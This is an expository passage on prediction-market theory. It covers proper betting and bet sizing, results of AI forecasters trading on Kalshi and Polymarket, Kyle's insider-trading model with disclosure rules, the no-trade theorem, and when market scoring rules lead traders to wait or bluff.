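Gu and colleagues start from the curve G behind a proper scoring rule and buy G′(p) − G′(q) contracts, which is the difference between the curve's slopes at the forecast and at the price. For the Brier score this is 2(p − q), so the bet is proportional to the forecaster's disagreement with the market. They call this proper betting and prove that

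expected profit = score gap + divergence − liquidity loss.

The score gap is the forecaster's expected score minus the market's. The divergence measures how far the forecast is from the price, and for the Brier score it is (p − q)². The liquidity loss is the amount that price impact adds to the cost of the purchase.

This formula shows why a poor forecaster can make money. In the earlier example from Gu and colleagues, a forecaster gave a 90% probability to an event with a true probability of 60% when the price was 0.50. Under proper betting with the Brier score, the forecaster buys 0.8 contracts. The table shows the expected result in dollars at a fixed price and against a market maker that uses the Brier score.

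| Market | Score gap | Divergence | Liquidity loss | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of 0.50 | −0.08 | 0.16 | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| Brier market maker | −0.08 | 0.16 | 0.16 | −0.08 |

Against the market maker, the forecaster keeps buying until the price reaches 0.90 and overpays for every contract bought above 0.60. Gu and colleagues prove that the liquidity loss always equals the divergence in such a market, so only the score gap remains. Exaggeration therefore costs forecasters money under a market scoring rule but not in a market with a fixed price.

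### Accuracy without profit

A forecaster can also score better than the market and still lose money. Gu and colleagues give an example with three possible outcomes. The forecast is 64%, 32% and 4%, the market prices are 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, and the true chances are 10%, 10% and 80%. Both the forecast and the prices are badly wrong, but the forecast has a slightly better Brier score. A Kelly bettor with this forecast splits its money across the outcomes in the same percentages and gets back 72 cents per dollar on average. Proper betting with the Brier score would make a profit on average.

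Gu and colleagues attribute the loss to the Kelly bettor's assumption that its forecast is correct. The choice of scoring rule also matters, because a Kelly bettor's wealth follows the log score, so a better Brier score doesn't prevent the loss. The forecaster's expected log score is worse than the market's because it gives the most likely outcome only 4%, compared with the market's 10%. A Kelly bettor whose expected log score is better than the market's makes money on average at fixed prices, because wealth grows on average if its logarithm does.

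Gu and colleagues also prove that proper betting is essentially the only strategy that is profitable at fixed prices whenever the forecast beats the market under the chosen score. Other strategies with this guarantee can differ in scale, or by adding equal numbers of contracts on every outcome, which together pay exactly what they cost. They can also differ when the forecast is far from the price, but their proportions must match those of proper betting as the forecast approaches the price. This requirement is weak in a market with two outcomes, because a forecaster that beats the market there has picked the right side, and a bet of any size on that side is profitable on average.

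Bet sizes matter more when the forecaster is better than the market only on average over many events. Suppose ten contracts each cost 0.50. For nine of them, the forecast is 52% and the true chance is 45%. For the tenth, both are 90%. The forecaster's average Brier score is better than the market's because of the tenth event. If the forecaster buys one contract on each event, its expected loss on the first nine is 45 cents and its expected gain on the tenth is 40 cents. Proper betting puts 20 times as much on the tenth event as on each of the others and has an expected profit of about 30 cents.

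### AI forecasts turned into bets

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports how AI models performed on Prophet Arena, a benchmark that compares their forecasts with prediction-market prices. The leading models had Brier scores similar to the market's and were better calibrated, but even GPT-5, which had the best return, got back less than a dollar for each dollar it bet. Most models got back less than 90 cents.

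Gu and colleagues tested whether better bet sizes would help, using 94,453 archived forecasts of Kalshi and Polymarket events from 18 AI forecasters, some of which were the same model with different prompts. Gu and colleagues simulated bets at the buying and selling prices at the time, assuming the bets didn't move them. Five forecasters had clearly better Brier scores than the market, and all five returned at least 25.9% on the money staked with proper betting. The table shows some of the results under the Brier score, as percentages of the money staked.

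| Forecaster | Score gap | Divergence | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (prompt B) | +11.7 | 27.2 | +38.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | 16.7 | +29.0 |
| GPT-5.5 (prompt B) | −15.4 | 32.2 | +16.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | −65.0 | 64.8 | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (prompt A) | −50.4 | 45.3 | −5.1 |

GPT-5.5 made a profit in this simulation even though it scored worse than the market, which the formula allows when trades don't move the price. The simulation therefore favours forecasters that disagree strongly with the market. In a real order book, their trades would move the price against them and reduce their gains.

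Bet sizing greatly affected returns. With equal bets on every market, the Gemini forecasts that returned 38.9% would have returned about 9%. With Kelly bets they lost the whole bankroll, but this was a poor test of the Kelly criterion. Gu and colleagues' stake formula divides the gap between the forecast and the price q by 1 − q even when betting against an event, whereas Beygelzimer and colleagues divide it by q. For a forecast of 60% and a price of 0.90, the first formula gives a stake of three times the bettor's wealth, and the second gives a third of that wealth. Gu and colleagues let the simulated bettor borrow when the stake exceeded its wealth, which a correct Kelly bettor would never need to do.

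Wang and colleagues also recalculated the returns from one set of forecasts, taken from their agent's archived Polymarket decisions, under five betting rules. Stakes of 10 dollars on each of 58 trades lost 10.7%, and stakes proportional to the gap between forecast and price lost 55.5%. The agent's full system, which rejected some trades and used a quarter of the Kelly stake, gained 15.9%. With so few trades, luck may account for much of the difference. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, so the one profitable result isn't evidence of accurate forecasting. The heavy loss from proportional stakes is consistent with the theory, because proper betting guarantees a profit only to forecasters that beat the market.

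In real trading, other factors also affect profit. All six models that Zhang and colleagues ran on Kalshi for 57 days in early 2026 lost money, with losses between 16.0% and 30.8%. During the four weeks when the models also had accounts on Polymarket, they lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi and 1.1% on Polymarket. On Polymarket, the models could choose among all markets, and one made no trades. Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled positions there and lost 1.85%, while GLM-4.7 won 10.5% and lost 0.09%. A trader can win often and still lose money if it buys likely outcomes at high prices.

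Gu and colleagues also ran a small live test of proper betting on Kalshi. For 26 days in April and May 2026, a Gemini 3 agent traded with $200 and ended with $360.67, a return of 80.3% after $26.31 in fees. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return was 24.2%. The test shows that the method can make a profit after real trading costs at this scale, but not that the agent has a lasting advantage. They also describe an earlier live trade, from late March 2026, in a market on the level of the US petroleum reserve. The agent noticed that the official measurement would come too early to include an announced release of oil. It bought 81 contracts at $0.12 and sold them the next day at $0.87.

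### What a company can learn from profit

The petroleum trade earned its profit before the contract paid out. When an agent resells its contracts, its profit depends on the resale price rather than the outcome, so it needs to predict what other traders will soon believe. Even if it holds every contract to the end, a profit larger than luck can explain shows only that, on average, it bought contracts for less than they were worth. The size of the profit also depends on how much the agent bets, its wealth and the depth of the market. Gu and colleagues illustrated this with four simulated forecasters that had the same Brier score, slightly worse than the market's. Under the same betting rule, their losses ranged from 30.4% to 76.8%.

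An agent has a reason to exaggerate if a company asks it for a probability, has a program place the proper bet at a fixed price, and pays the agent the profit. If the price is 0.50 and the agent believes the probability is 80%, a report of r earns it an expected 2(r − 0.50) × 0.30 dollars, which is 18 cents for reporting 80% and 30 cents for reporting 100%. Proper betting makes an accurate forecast profitable, but the true belief is the most profitable report only when the price impact matches the scoring rule, as it does in Hanson's market.

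## Why does a trader who moves the price hold information back?

In Hanson's market, a formula fixes how far each purchase moves the price. In most other markets, the price moves because whoever sells to a large buyer suspects that the buyer knows something. Kyle calculated how much an informed trader should buy when sellers react this way. In the simplest version of his model, the trader buys half the amount that would bring the price to its belief.

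### One round of trading

Kyle's market has one asset, whose value v becomes public after trading ends. Before trading, everyone believes v follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. Trading then happens in two steps.

In the first step, a risk-neutral insider that already knows the asset's value, v, orders x shares. At the same time, the noise traders order a random total of u shares, with mean zero and standard deviation z. A negative order is a sale. In the second step, the market makers see only the total, x + u, and fill it at a single price equal to the asset's expected value given that total. They break even on average, as competition among them would ensure.

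Kyle looks for an equilibrium, in which each side's rule is the best response to the other's, and finds exactly one in which both rules are linear:

x = β(v − m)

price = m + λ(x + u)

Here β is the insider's trading intensity, and λ is the price impact of one share. Since the insider expects the noise orders to average zero, it expects a profit of

(v − m − λx)x.

This is largest when x = (v − m)/(2λ), so β = 1/(2λ).

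The market makers know β and use it to interpret the total. The insider's orders have a variance of β²s² and the noise orders a variance of z². The best estimate of v therefore rises, for each share in the total, by

λ = βs²/(β²s² + z²).

Solving the two equations together gives β = z/s and λ = s/(2z).

Suppose the asset's value has a mean of $50 and a standard deviation of $10, and the noise orders have a standard deviation of 100 shares. Then the trading intensity is 10 and the price impact is $0.05 a share. An insider who knows the value is $70 orders 10 × 20 = 200 shares. The table compares this order with others, keeping the market makers' rule unchanged.

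| Shares bought | Expected price | Gain per share | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $55 | $15 | $1,500 |
| 200 | $60 | $10 | $2,000 |
| 300 | $65 | $5 | $1,500 |
| 400 | $70 | $0 | $0 |

Buying 400 shares would bring the expected price to the true value and leave no profit. With an order of 200 shares, adding one more would gain the insider about $10, but it would also raise the price of the other 200 by 5 cents each, which costs $10.

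In Kyle's auction every share trades at the same final price, so buying more shares raises the price the insider pays for all of them. That is why the insider holds back even though it trades only once. In the launch market, each contract cost the price at the moment of purchase, so later purchases didn't make earlier ones more expensive.

The insider's orders have a standard deviation of 100 shares (10 shares per dollar × $10), the same as the noise orders. Half of the variation in the total order therefore comes from information, and seeing the total halves the variance of v, from 100 to 50. The market makers know the insider's rule and allow for it, so when they set a price of $60, the asset is worth $60 on average. But the insider knows the value exactly, while someone who sees only the price is still uncertain about it, with a standard deviation of about $7.

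More noise trading wouldn't make the price less informative. If the standard deviation of the noise orders doubled to 200 shares, the price impact would halve and the insider would buy 400 shares instead of 200. The expected price would still be $60, and the insider's expected profit would double to $4,000. Averaged over the asset's possible values, the insider earns sz/2, which is $500 with the original numbers, and the noise traders lose the same amount.

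The insider also can't profit from disguising its order by adding a random number of shares, as Vives (2009) explains in *Information and Learning in Markets*. The market makers set λ according to what they expect the insider to do, and they can't see whether it has randomised, so random shares only move the order away from the most profitable size. With the numbers above, a random component with a standard deviation of 100 shares would cost the insider $500 on average, its entire average profit.

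### Several rounds of trading

Suppose the same trading is split across two auctions, each with half the noise variance. Solving Kyle's equations gives a price impact of about $0.065 a share in the first auction and $0.059 in the second. The insider that knows the value is $70 buys about 94 shares in the first auction. If it cared only about that auction's profit, it would buy about 153 at the same price impact. It doesn't buy the other 59 because they would raise the second auction's starting price. In the second auction, with no later profit to protect, it buys about 118 shares on average.

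Kyle also lets the time between auctions shrink to zero, so trading becomes continuous. The table compares the three cases, each with the same total noise over the day.

| Trading during the day | Price impact per share | Variance left at the close | Insider's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One auction | $0.05 | 50 | $500 |
| Two auctions | $0.065, then $0.059 | 35 | $621 |
| Continuous | $0.10 | 0 | $1,000 |

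With continuous trading, the insider earns twice as much as in a single auction, yet by the close the price reflects everything the insider knew. The insider can buy in many small orders, each at the current price, so it no longer has to stop halfway to avoid raising the price of its earlier purchases.

The information comes out at a constant rate. The variance falls from 100 to 75 a quarter of the way through the day, and to 50 by midday. If the asset is worth $70, the insider on average buys 200 shares over the day at a steady pace, and the average price climbs from $50 in the morning to $60 at midday and $70 at the close. The insider changes this pace when noise traders move the price, buying faster after they push it down. Someone who has to decide at midday gets only half of the information the insider had in the morning.

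Kyle shows that price impact must stay the same throughout the day. If it were going to fall, the insider could earn unlimited profits by buying heavily while trades moved the price a lot, then selling when they moved it little. If it were going to rise, the insider would trade on all its information immediately. Neither is compatible with equilibrium. Kyle's insider therefore withholds information but doesn't bluff, meaning that it never trades against what it knows.

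This slow pace depends on the insider being patient and indifferent to risk. Holden and Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Risk aversion, imperfect competition, and long-lived information*, found that a risk-averse insider trades much faster, because waiting exposes it to unpredictable future prices. Vives describes a model by Chau and Vayanos in which the insider keeps receiving new information. If the insider is also impatient, for example because its information may leak or go out of date, it reveals each piece faster as trading becomes more frequent.

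Kyle's model also assumes that noise traders ignore prices, whereas many real traders buy after a rise or after a fall. *A Continuous-Time Kyle Model with Price-Responsive Traders* (Noh, 2026) adds both types. The equilibrium is close to Kyle's when these traders react weakly to prices, but when they react strongly it can break down, and there may be several equilibria instead of one.

### When other traders also have information

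If two insiders know the asset's value, neither can keep the price low by holding back alone. In a single auction with the numbers above, each buys about 141 shares when the value is $70, for a total of about 283, compared with 200 for a lone insider. The expected price rises to about $63, and each insider expects to earn about $943. They could earn more in total if both bought less, but each bears only part of the cost when its own purchases raise the price. The variance left after the auction is 33, compared with 50 when there is only one insider.

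With repeated trading, insiders race to use their information, because one can take any profit that another leaves for later. Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992), in *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition*, showed that when two or more insiders share the same information, their trades reveal most of it very rapidly. As the time between auctions shrinks to zero, the price reveals all of it immediately.

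Vives describes work by Foster and Viswanathan on insiders who have different information and can learn from each other's trades. An insider that trades aggressively reveals more to its rival than to the market makers, because the rival can combine the trade with a signal of its own. Each insider therefore has a reason to wait for the other to trade first.

Insiders who know different things have more reason to wait as the day goes on. Suppose the asset is worth $50 plus two amounts, and each insider knows one of them. The market makers learn from early trading roughly what the two amounts add up to, say $20. If one insider's amount is $15, the other's is probably close to $5. One insider now thinks the asset is worth more than its price while the other may think it is worth less, so each wants to see what the other does before trading. Back, Cao and Willard (2000), in *Imperfect Competition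 among Informed Traders*, proved that when insiders have different information, the price is less informative after some point in the day than it would be with a single informed trader. So much private information remains near the end that the market makers protect themselves by moving the price sharply in response to orders, and trading almost stops.

More competitors don't guarantee a more informative price. In *Information and Competition with Speculation and Hedging*, Lee and Kyle (2017) studied an auction without noise traders, in which everyone trades both on information and to hedge existing risks. Because traders account for their own price impact, the market can't be both fully informationally efficient and perfectly competitive, even with infinitely many traders.

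### Making the insider publish its trades

Since market makers see only total orders, an obvious remedy is to make the insider publish its own. US law requires company insiders to report their trades in their company's shares. *Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades* (Huddart, Hughes and Levine, 2001) adds such a rule to Kyle's model, requiring the insider to disclose how much it traded in each auction before the next one begins.

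In the example with two auctions, the insider's original plan no longer works under this rule. The insider would buy 94 shares, and anyone who knew its trading intensity of about 4.7 could work out that the asset was worth $20 more than its starting price. The market makers would then set the price at $70 and stop adjusting it to orders, believing they had nothing left to learn. But if they did that, the insider could first buy a misleading number of shares and then trade an unlimited amount at the wrong price.

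In Huddart and colleagues' solution, the insider adds a random number of shares to every order except the last. In this example, the insider, who knows the value is $70, buys 100 shares in the first auction, plus or minus a random number with a standard deviation of 50. The price impact is $0.05 in both auctions. After disclosure, the market makers raise their estimate of the value by $0.10 for each share the insider bought. The table shows what the insider then expects to earn from different first orders.

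| First order | Profit in first auction | Estimate after disclosure | Profit in second auction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 200 | $2,000 | $70 | $0 | $2,000 |
| Buy 100 | $1,500 | $60 | $500 | $2,000 |
| No trade | $0 | $50 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Sell 100 | −$2,500 | $40 | $4,500 | $2,000 |

The insider's total profit is the same for every first order, so the insider loses nothing by choosing that order partly at random, and the randomness keeps the market makers from working out the value. Adding random shares is profitable only under disclosure, because then the market makers see the disguised order and base the next price on it.

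Some of these random orders are bluffs. An insider who knows the asset is worth $55 aims to buy 25 shares, but the random part turns the order into a sale about 31% of the time. Disclosure can therefore lead insiders to trade against what they know instead of simply withholding it. Vives notes that bluffing can also occur without disclosure. In a model by Chakraborty and Yilmaz, it happens when it is uncertain whether there is an insider and many trading periods remain.

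Despite the disguise, disclosure makes the price more informative. With disclosure, the variance left before the second auction is 50 instead of 69, and the insider's average profit over both auctions falls from $621 to $500.

The insider also has less reason to disguise its trades if it expects to learn more later. *Kyle Meets Friedman*, by Yan, Yang and colleagues, models an insider that receives information over time and saves some when it expects less in future, as a consumer does with income. If the first of two signals accounts for 70% of the variance in the asset's value, the insider uses part of that signal in the first auction and adds a random number of shares to its order to hide the rest. If the first signal accounts for only 40%, the insider uses all of it immediately and adds no random shares.

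When several traders have different information, disclosure also gives them less reason to wait. Cao, Ma and Ye (2012), in *Manipulation, Coordination and Competition*, studied two informed traders who must both disclose their trades. The traders learn about each other's signals sooner and trade more aggressively, so prices are more informative at all times than without disclosure. If each trader's signal is very imprecise, disclosure can also raise their profits, because each learns more from the other's trades than the market makers do.

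### Why anyone trades with an insider

Without noise traders, nobody has a reason to trade with an insider. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved this as the no-trade theorem. Its conditions are:

- Before any private information arrives, the traders have already made every exchange that could benefit one of them without harming another. They therefore have no need for cash or insurance that trading could meet.
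- No trader likes risk for its own sake.
- The traders agree on how to interpret information, though they may start with different beliefs about the outcome.
- When a trade takes place, it is common knowledge that everyone accepts it. Everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Under these conditions, private information can't lead to a trade that anyone strictly prefers over not trading. If all traders are strictly risk-averse, they don't trade at all.

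The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some traders' information led them all to accept a trade, and at least one strictly gained. Before receiving any information, they could have agreed to make that trade whenever those circumstances arose. That agreement would have benefited at least one of them without harming the others, which contradicts the first condition, that no such exchange remained.

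Milgrom and Stokey illustrate the reasoning with a bet between two people, here called Ann and Bob. Bob pays Ann $1 if an event happens, and Ann pays Bob $1 if it doesn't. There are five possible states of the world, with these probabilities:

| State | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

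Ann can't tell state 1 from state 2, or state 3 from state 4, but she recognises state 5. Bob recognises state 1 but can't tell state 2 from state 3, or state 4 from state 5. If the true state is 3, Ann knows only that it is 3 or 4 and puts the chance of the event at two thirds, while Bob knows only that it is 2 or 3 and puts it at one third. Each expects to win, so they bet if they think no further.

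Now suppose each considers when the other would accept. Bob would refuse in state 1, where the event is 80% likely. If Ann knew only that the state was 1 or 2, she could therefore infer from Bob's acceptance that it was 2, where she would probably lose, so she would refuse. She would also refuse in state 5. If Bob knew only that the state was 4 or 5, he could therefore infer from Ann's acceptance that it was 4, where he would probably lose, so he would refuse too. Both would then accept only in state 3, where the event has an even chance. Neither expects to gain there, so the slightest dislike of risk is enough to make them refuse.

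Information can still reach the price without any trading. Milgrom and Stokey show that if the market reopens after the signals arrive, there is an equilibrium in which nobody trades, but the change in prices reveals all the traders' combined information. The informed traders earn nothing from their information, because any attempt to profit from it would put it into the price.

Real people trade on information, so at least one of the conditions must fail. Kyle's model relies on noise traders, who are a convenient assumption rather than an observation. *Noise Traders* (Dow and Gorton, 2006) describes them as agents whose existence theorists have hypothesised.

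Prices can be informative even when traders trade slowly. *Smooth Trading with Overconfidence and Market Power* (Kyle, Obizhaeva and Wang, 2018) models a market without noise traders, in which each trader thinks its own signal is more accurate than the others think it is. In the one-round version, people trade only if each believes its own signal is somewhat more than twice as accurate as the others' signals. In the continuous version, traders build up their positions slowly to limit their price impact, yet the price immediately reflects all the information in the market. This happens because each trader states how much it would buy or sell at every possible price, which lets the others infer the average opinion from the price.

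### Does someone have to hide information for anyone to look for it?

The no-trade theorem raises a problem for anyone who wants prices to reveal everything at once, because finding things out often costs money, and a trader that can't profit from information has no reason to pay for it. In 1980 Grossman and Stiglitz argued from this, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, that prices must leave some information unrevealed. If prices revealed everything, nobody would pay for information. Prices would then reveal nothing, and it would be worth paying for information again.

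In their model, an asset's return has one part that any trader can learn for a cost c and another part that nobody can learn. Random changes in the supply of the asset partly hide what the informed traders know. Traders keep paying for information until those who have paid are no better off than those who haven't. If some traders pay and others don't, the squared correlation between the price and the part that traders can learn is

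1 − (e^(2ac) − 1)/k,

where a measures the traders' aversion to risk and k is the variance of the part they can learn divided by the variance of the other part. A value of 1 would mean that the price revealed everything worth paying for. When k is 1 and ac is 0.1, the result is about 0.78. If information becomes ten times cheaper, it rises to about 0.98. The amount of noise doesn't appear in the formula, because more noise makes information more profitable and more traders then pay for it.

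*On the Informational Role of Prices with Rational Expectations* reaches a stronger conclusion for markets where prices reveal all of traders' information. In these markets, a trader has no reason to acquire information even if nobody else has any, because the price would reveal it to everyone.

Kyle's insider gets its information for free. In the single-auction example, knowing the asset's value is worth $500 on average, so an insider would pay $300 for an investigation that revealed it. But it would pay nothing if the price were going to reveal the result before the insider could trade. *Strategic trading and unobservable information* extends Kyle's model so that the trader also chooses when to buy information. The information is likely to be worth more when the asset's value is more uncertain or noise trading increases.

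This argument justifies only enough concealment to cover the cost of the investigation. In Kyle's auction, the price leaves out half of the information whether the investigation cost $300, $100 or nothing. If the insider learned the asset's value through its ordinary work, its $500 is not needed to encourage research.

In the two-auction example, disclosure lowers the insider's average profit from $621 to $500. If the investigation costs $400, it is profitable either way, and disclosure gives everyone else a better price. If it costs $550, disclosure makes it unprofitable, so the insider doesn't investigate, and the price stays at $50 with the full variance of 100. A regulator would need to know the cost of research to tell which case it faced.

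Competition can discourage research in the same way. When two insiders both know the value, each earns about $236 on average in a single auction, so if the investigation costs $300, a second trader wouldn't pay for it. With very frequent trading, competition between them would leave almost no profit to cover either one's costs.

Informed traders sometimes conceal more than they must to make research worthwhile. Laffont and Maskin studied a large trader with private information about an asset's average return. They argue that if the return doesn't vary too much, the trader will typically prefer a price that reveals none of this information. The other traders are then also better off than in any equilibrium where the price does reveal it. But this doesn't help someone outside the market who uses the price as a forecast.

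A scoring rule can also pay for research. Suppose the company with the product launch starts with a belief of 50%, and an investigation would move that belief to either 80% or 20%. Under a payment of $1 minus the Brier score, investigating raises the agent's expected payment by 9 cents. If the investigation costs $300, the company can make it worthwhile for the agent by multiplying the payment by slightly more than 3,333. It can also subtract what a report of 50% would earn, as a market scoring rule does. The company then pays a little over $300 on average and learns the agent's full belief as soon as the investigation ends.

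The company has to pay this $300 itself, whereas in Kyle's market the noise traders cover the cost of the insider's research. The company also has to know which question to ask. An insider that discovers an unexpected problem can profit by selling shares, even if nobody had thought to ask about it.

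## Why do traders wait or bluff even when the market pays by score?

A market scoring rule pays each trader for improving the score of the price, so a trader that moves only once does best by betting truthfully. Chen and colleagues point out that this is also true of a trader with several moves if it ignores how each move affects its profit from later ones. But a trader that looks ahead also cares about the price it will find when it trades again, because it earns more by correcting a less accurate price.

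### Alice, Bob, Alice

In the smallest market with this problem, Alice moves first, then Bob, then Alice again. Suppose the company's product needs two components and will launch on time only if both arrive on time. Each has a 50% chance of arriving on time, independently of the other. Alice knows whether the first component will be on time, and Bob knows whether the second will. The price starts at 0.25, and the sponsor pays by the log score with b set at $1.

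If Alice reveals her news at once, she moves the price to 0.50 when the news is good and to 0 when it is bad. Bob then knows her news as well as his own and sets the price to 1 or 0, so Alice has nothing left to correct. If she waits, she leaves the price at 0.25 whatever her news is. Bob moves it to 0.50 or 0, and Alice makes the final correction.

Moving the price from 0.25 to 0.50 earns ln(0.50/0.25), or $0.693, if the launch is on time. If it is late, the payment is ln(0.50/0.75), a loss of $0.405. Moving the price from 0.25 to 0 earns ln(1/0.75), or $0.288, if the launch is late. The table shows Alice's total payment in dollars for the four equally likely combinations of news.

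| Alice's news | Bob's news | Alice reveals at once | Alice waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | +0.693 | +0.693 |
| Good | Bad | −0.405 | 0 |
| Bad | Good | +0.288 | +0.693 |
| Bad | Bad | +0.288 | 0 |
| Average | | +0.216 | +0.347 |

Alice earns about 60% more on average by waiting than by revealing her news, and waiting is better for her whether the news is good or bad. She expects $0.347 from waiting in either case, compared with $0.144 from revealing good news and $0.288 from revealing bad news. Since she waits in both cases, Bob learns nothing from the unchanged price.

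Bob reveals his news even though Alice will profit from it, because his payment depends only on the price he finds, the price he sets and the outcome. Alice's last move changes none of these. If his news is good, he believes the launch has a 50% chance of being on time. He then expects $0.144 if he moves the price to 0.50 and $0.123 if he stops at 0.40. Alice is truthful on her last move for the same reason. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) proves that in every equilibrium of such a market, each trader reports its true belief at its final opportunity.

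*False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) explains these payments using entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The entropy of an event with probability p is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). It is 0 when the outcome is certain and peaks at 0.693 when p is one half. Under the log score, a trader that truthfully reveals a signal expects to earn the average amount by which the signal reduces entropy.

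In the example, entropy starts at 0.562. After one trader reveals their news, the price is 0.50 half the time and 0 the other half, so entropy averages 0.347. The first trader to reveal their news therefore earns 0.562 − 0.347, or about 0.216, and the second earns the remaining 0.347. Together they always earn 0.562, so Alice does best by leaving Bob as little as possible.

Revealing only part of her news doesn't help Alice. If she tossed a coin to decide whether to reveal her news or wait, and Bob could see which she did, she would earn $0.281, the average of the payments for revealing and waiting. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that when the two signals are independent, no partial disclosure on the first move earns more than staying silent and revealing everything at the end.

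### When waiting loses

Suppose Alice and Bob have each read a different test report on the same critical component. Each report is favourable before 80% of on-time launches and 20% of late ones, and the two reports' errors are independent. The price starts at 0.50.

If Alice reveals her report at once, she moves the price to 0.80 or 0.20 and expects to earn $0.193. If she waits, Bob makes that move first. When their reports agree, which happens 68% of the time, she can only move the price from 0.80 to 0.94, or from 0.20 to 0.06, and expects $0.081. When they disagree, she moves the price back to 0.50 and expects $0.223. On average, waiting earns her $0.126, about a third less than revealing at once.

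The test reports are substitute signals, because each is less useful to someone who already knows the other. The two pieces of news about the deliveries are complement signals, because knowing one makes the other more useful. In Chen and Waggoner's weather example, a barometer reading and a look at the clouds give a commuter much the same information about rain. Temperature and dew point may each provide little information alone, but rain is likely when the two are close together.

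*The Structure of Signals* (Wellman, Hong and Page, 2012) relates the distinction to cause and effect. Two readings of the same fact are effects of it, and once an observer knows the fact, one reading gives no further information about the other. Statisticians call such signals conditionally independent. The two deliveries are separate causes of the outcome, so they are independent before the outcome is known. Under the log score, conditionally independent signals are substitutes and independent signals are complements.

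### The general result

Chen and Waggoner extend the analysis to any number of traders, any fixed order of moves and any strictly proper scoring rule. In their definition, signals are substitutes if learning one improves the expected score less when the forecaster already knows more. The condition must hold even when the forecaster has only a vague or partly random hint about another signal, because traders could choose to release such hints. Complements are defined the same way, except that learning a signal improves the expected score more when the forecaster already knows more.

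If the signals are strict substitutes, in every equilibrium each trader reports its full belief before the next new trader's first turn. If they are strict complements, traders delay as long as possible. Suppose the traders move in the order Alice, Bob, Carol, Alice, Bob, Carol. Bob then reveals nothing until Alice has made her last move, and Carol reveals nothing until Bob has made his. Alice gains nothing by waiting for her second move, since nobody else will reveal anything before it.

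The result for complements covers only equilibria that don't rely on empty threats. For example, Bob might threaten to reveal nothing if Alice departs from an agreed plan, but this threat is empty because he would still earn most by reporting his true belief after she departed.

Chen and Waggoner also prove the converse. If signals are not substitutes, immediate revelation is not an equilibrium for some order of moves. If they are not complements, the longest delay is not an equilibrium for some set of traders and order of moves. The theorems require different sets of signals to lead to different probabilities, so that traders can infer one another's signals from the price. The example with two deliveries doesn't meet this condition, because Bob's news makes no difference to the probability after bad news from Alice, so the payments in the table have to be worked out directly.

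These theorems unified earlier results about the log score. In 2007 Chen, Reeves and colleagues showed that traders with conditionally independent signals reveal them as early as possible. In 2008 Stanko Dimitrov and Rahul Sami found that this fails when signals are independent, although the information eventually comes out if trading continues forever and later payments count for less. The two groups combined and extended their work in the 2010 paper by Chen and colleagues. In 2013 Xi Alice Gao, Jie Zhang and Yiling Chen proved that in a market with a fixed number of rounds, traders with independent signals delay as long as they can.

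Many signals are partly substitutes and partly complements. Suppose Alice and Bob have both read the same test report, and each also knows about one of the two deliveries. Alice would like to reveal the report before Bob does but keep her delivery news for later. In 2018 Kong and Schoenebeck showed that even a single yes-or-no signal can have both properties, so that a trader does best by revealing part of it immediately and the rest at the end.

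An agent may also wait because it expects to learn more. Ban gives an example in which an expert and the public receive signals about an unknown number. Each signal is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same unknown amount, so anyone who sees one high signal and one low signal can find the number exactly by averaging them. The expert receives a signal on Sunday, the public receives one on Monday, and the expert receives another on Tuesday.

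If the expert reveals Sunday's signal, there is a 50% chance that the public will find the number on Monday, and only a 25% chance that Tuesday's signal will let the expert find it first. If the expert says nothing on Sunday, the chance of announcing the exact number on Tuesday rises to 75%. The expert does better by staying silent because the log score rewards an exact answer so highly.

The same incentives can arise without a market. Chen and Waggoner discuss a model of question-and-answer forums by Shaili Jain, Yiling Chen and David Parkes, in which each person posts at most one answer and chooses when to post it. The asker rewards the person whose answer makes the combined answers good enough. People whose knowledge overlaps with others' hurry to answer, while people whose knowledge is useful only in combination with others' wait for them to post first. Some machine-learning contests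 pay participants for improving a shared model, so participants also have to choose whether to hurry or wait.

### How much the scoring rule matters

The same signals can be substitutes under one scoring rule and behave like complements under another. Suppose Alice and Bob have the two test reports, but the company already thinks an on-time launch is 90% likely. One unfavourable report lowers this to 69%, and two lower it to 36%. The table shows Alice's average earnings in dollars when the market pays for improvement in the log score or the Brier score.

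| Payment | Alice reveals at once | Alice waits |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | 0.073 | 0.059 |
| Brier score | 0.015 | 0.019 |

Alice should reveal her report immediately under the log score, but under the Brier score she earns about a quarter more by waiting. One report alone can't change a confident belief much, but two unfavourable reports can. Chen and Waggoner use these probabilities to show that conditionally independent signals aren't always substitutes under the Brier score.

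Ban studied normally distributed signals, a common assumption in forecasts of quantities such as company earnings. Under the log score, telling the truth immediately is best only if the errors in Alice's and Bob's signals have a low correlation. Under the Brier score, it is never best for someone who will make another prediction. Both rules are strictly proper, so properness doesn't indicate how an agent will behave when it reports repeatedly.

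Changing the rule can also turn complements into substitutes. Suppose the company pays Alice and Bob only for improving its decision about whether to sell one launch contract at 0.25. The first trader to reveal their delivery news earns 12.5 cents on average, and the second earns 6.25 cents. Chen and Waggoner analyse the mirror image of this case and show that a small change can make such a rule strictly proper without removing the effect. More generally, they suggest rewarding changes near the starting probability more than changes further away.

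But no design works for all signals. Suppose an event happens if exactly one of two fair, independent coins lands heads, and Alice and Bob each see one coin. Either coin alone leaves the probability at 50%, so no scoring rule can pay for the first one revealed. All the value comes from the second, which settles the outcome. Chen and Waggoner prove that these signals are complements under every scoring rule, even if the coins are biased, as long as both have the same chance of heads, between 25% and 75%.

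### When bluffing pays

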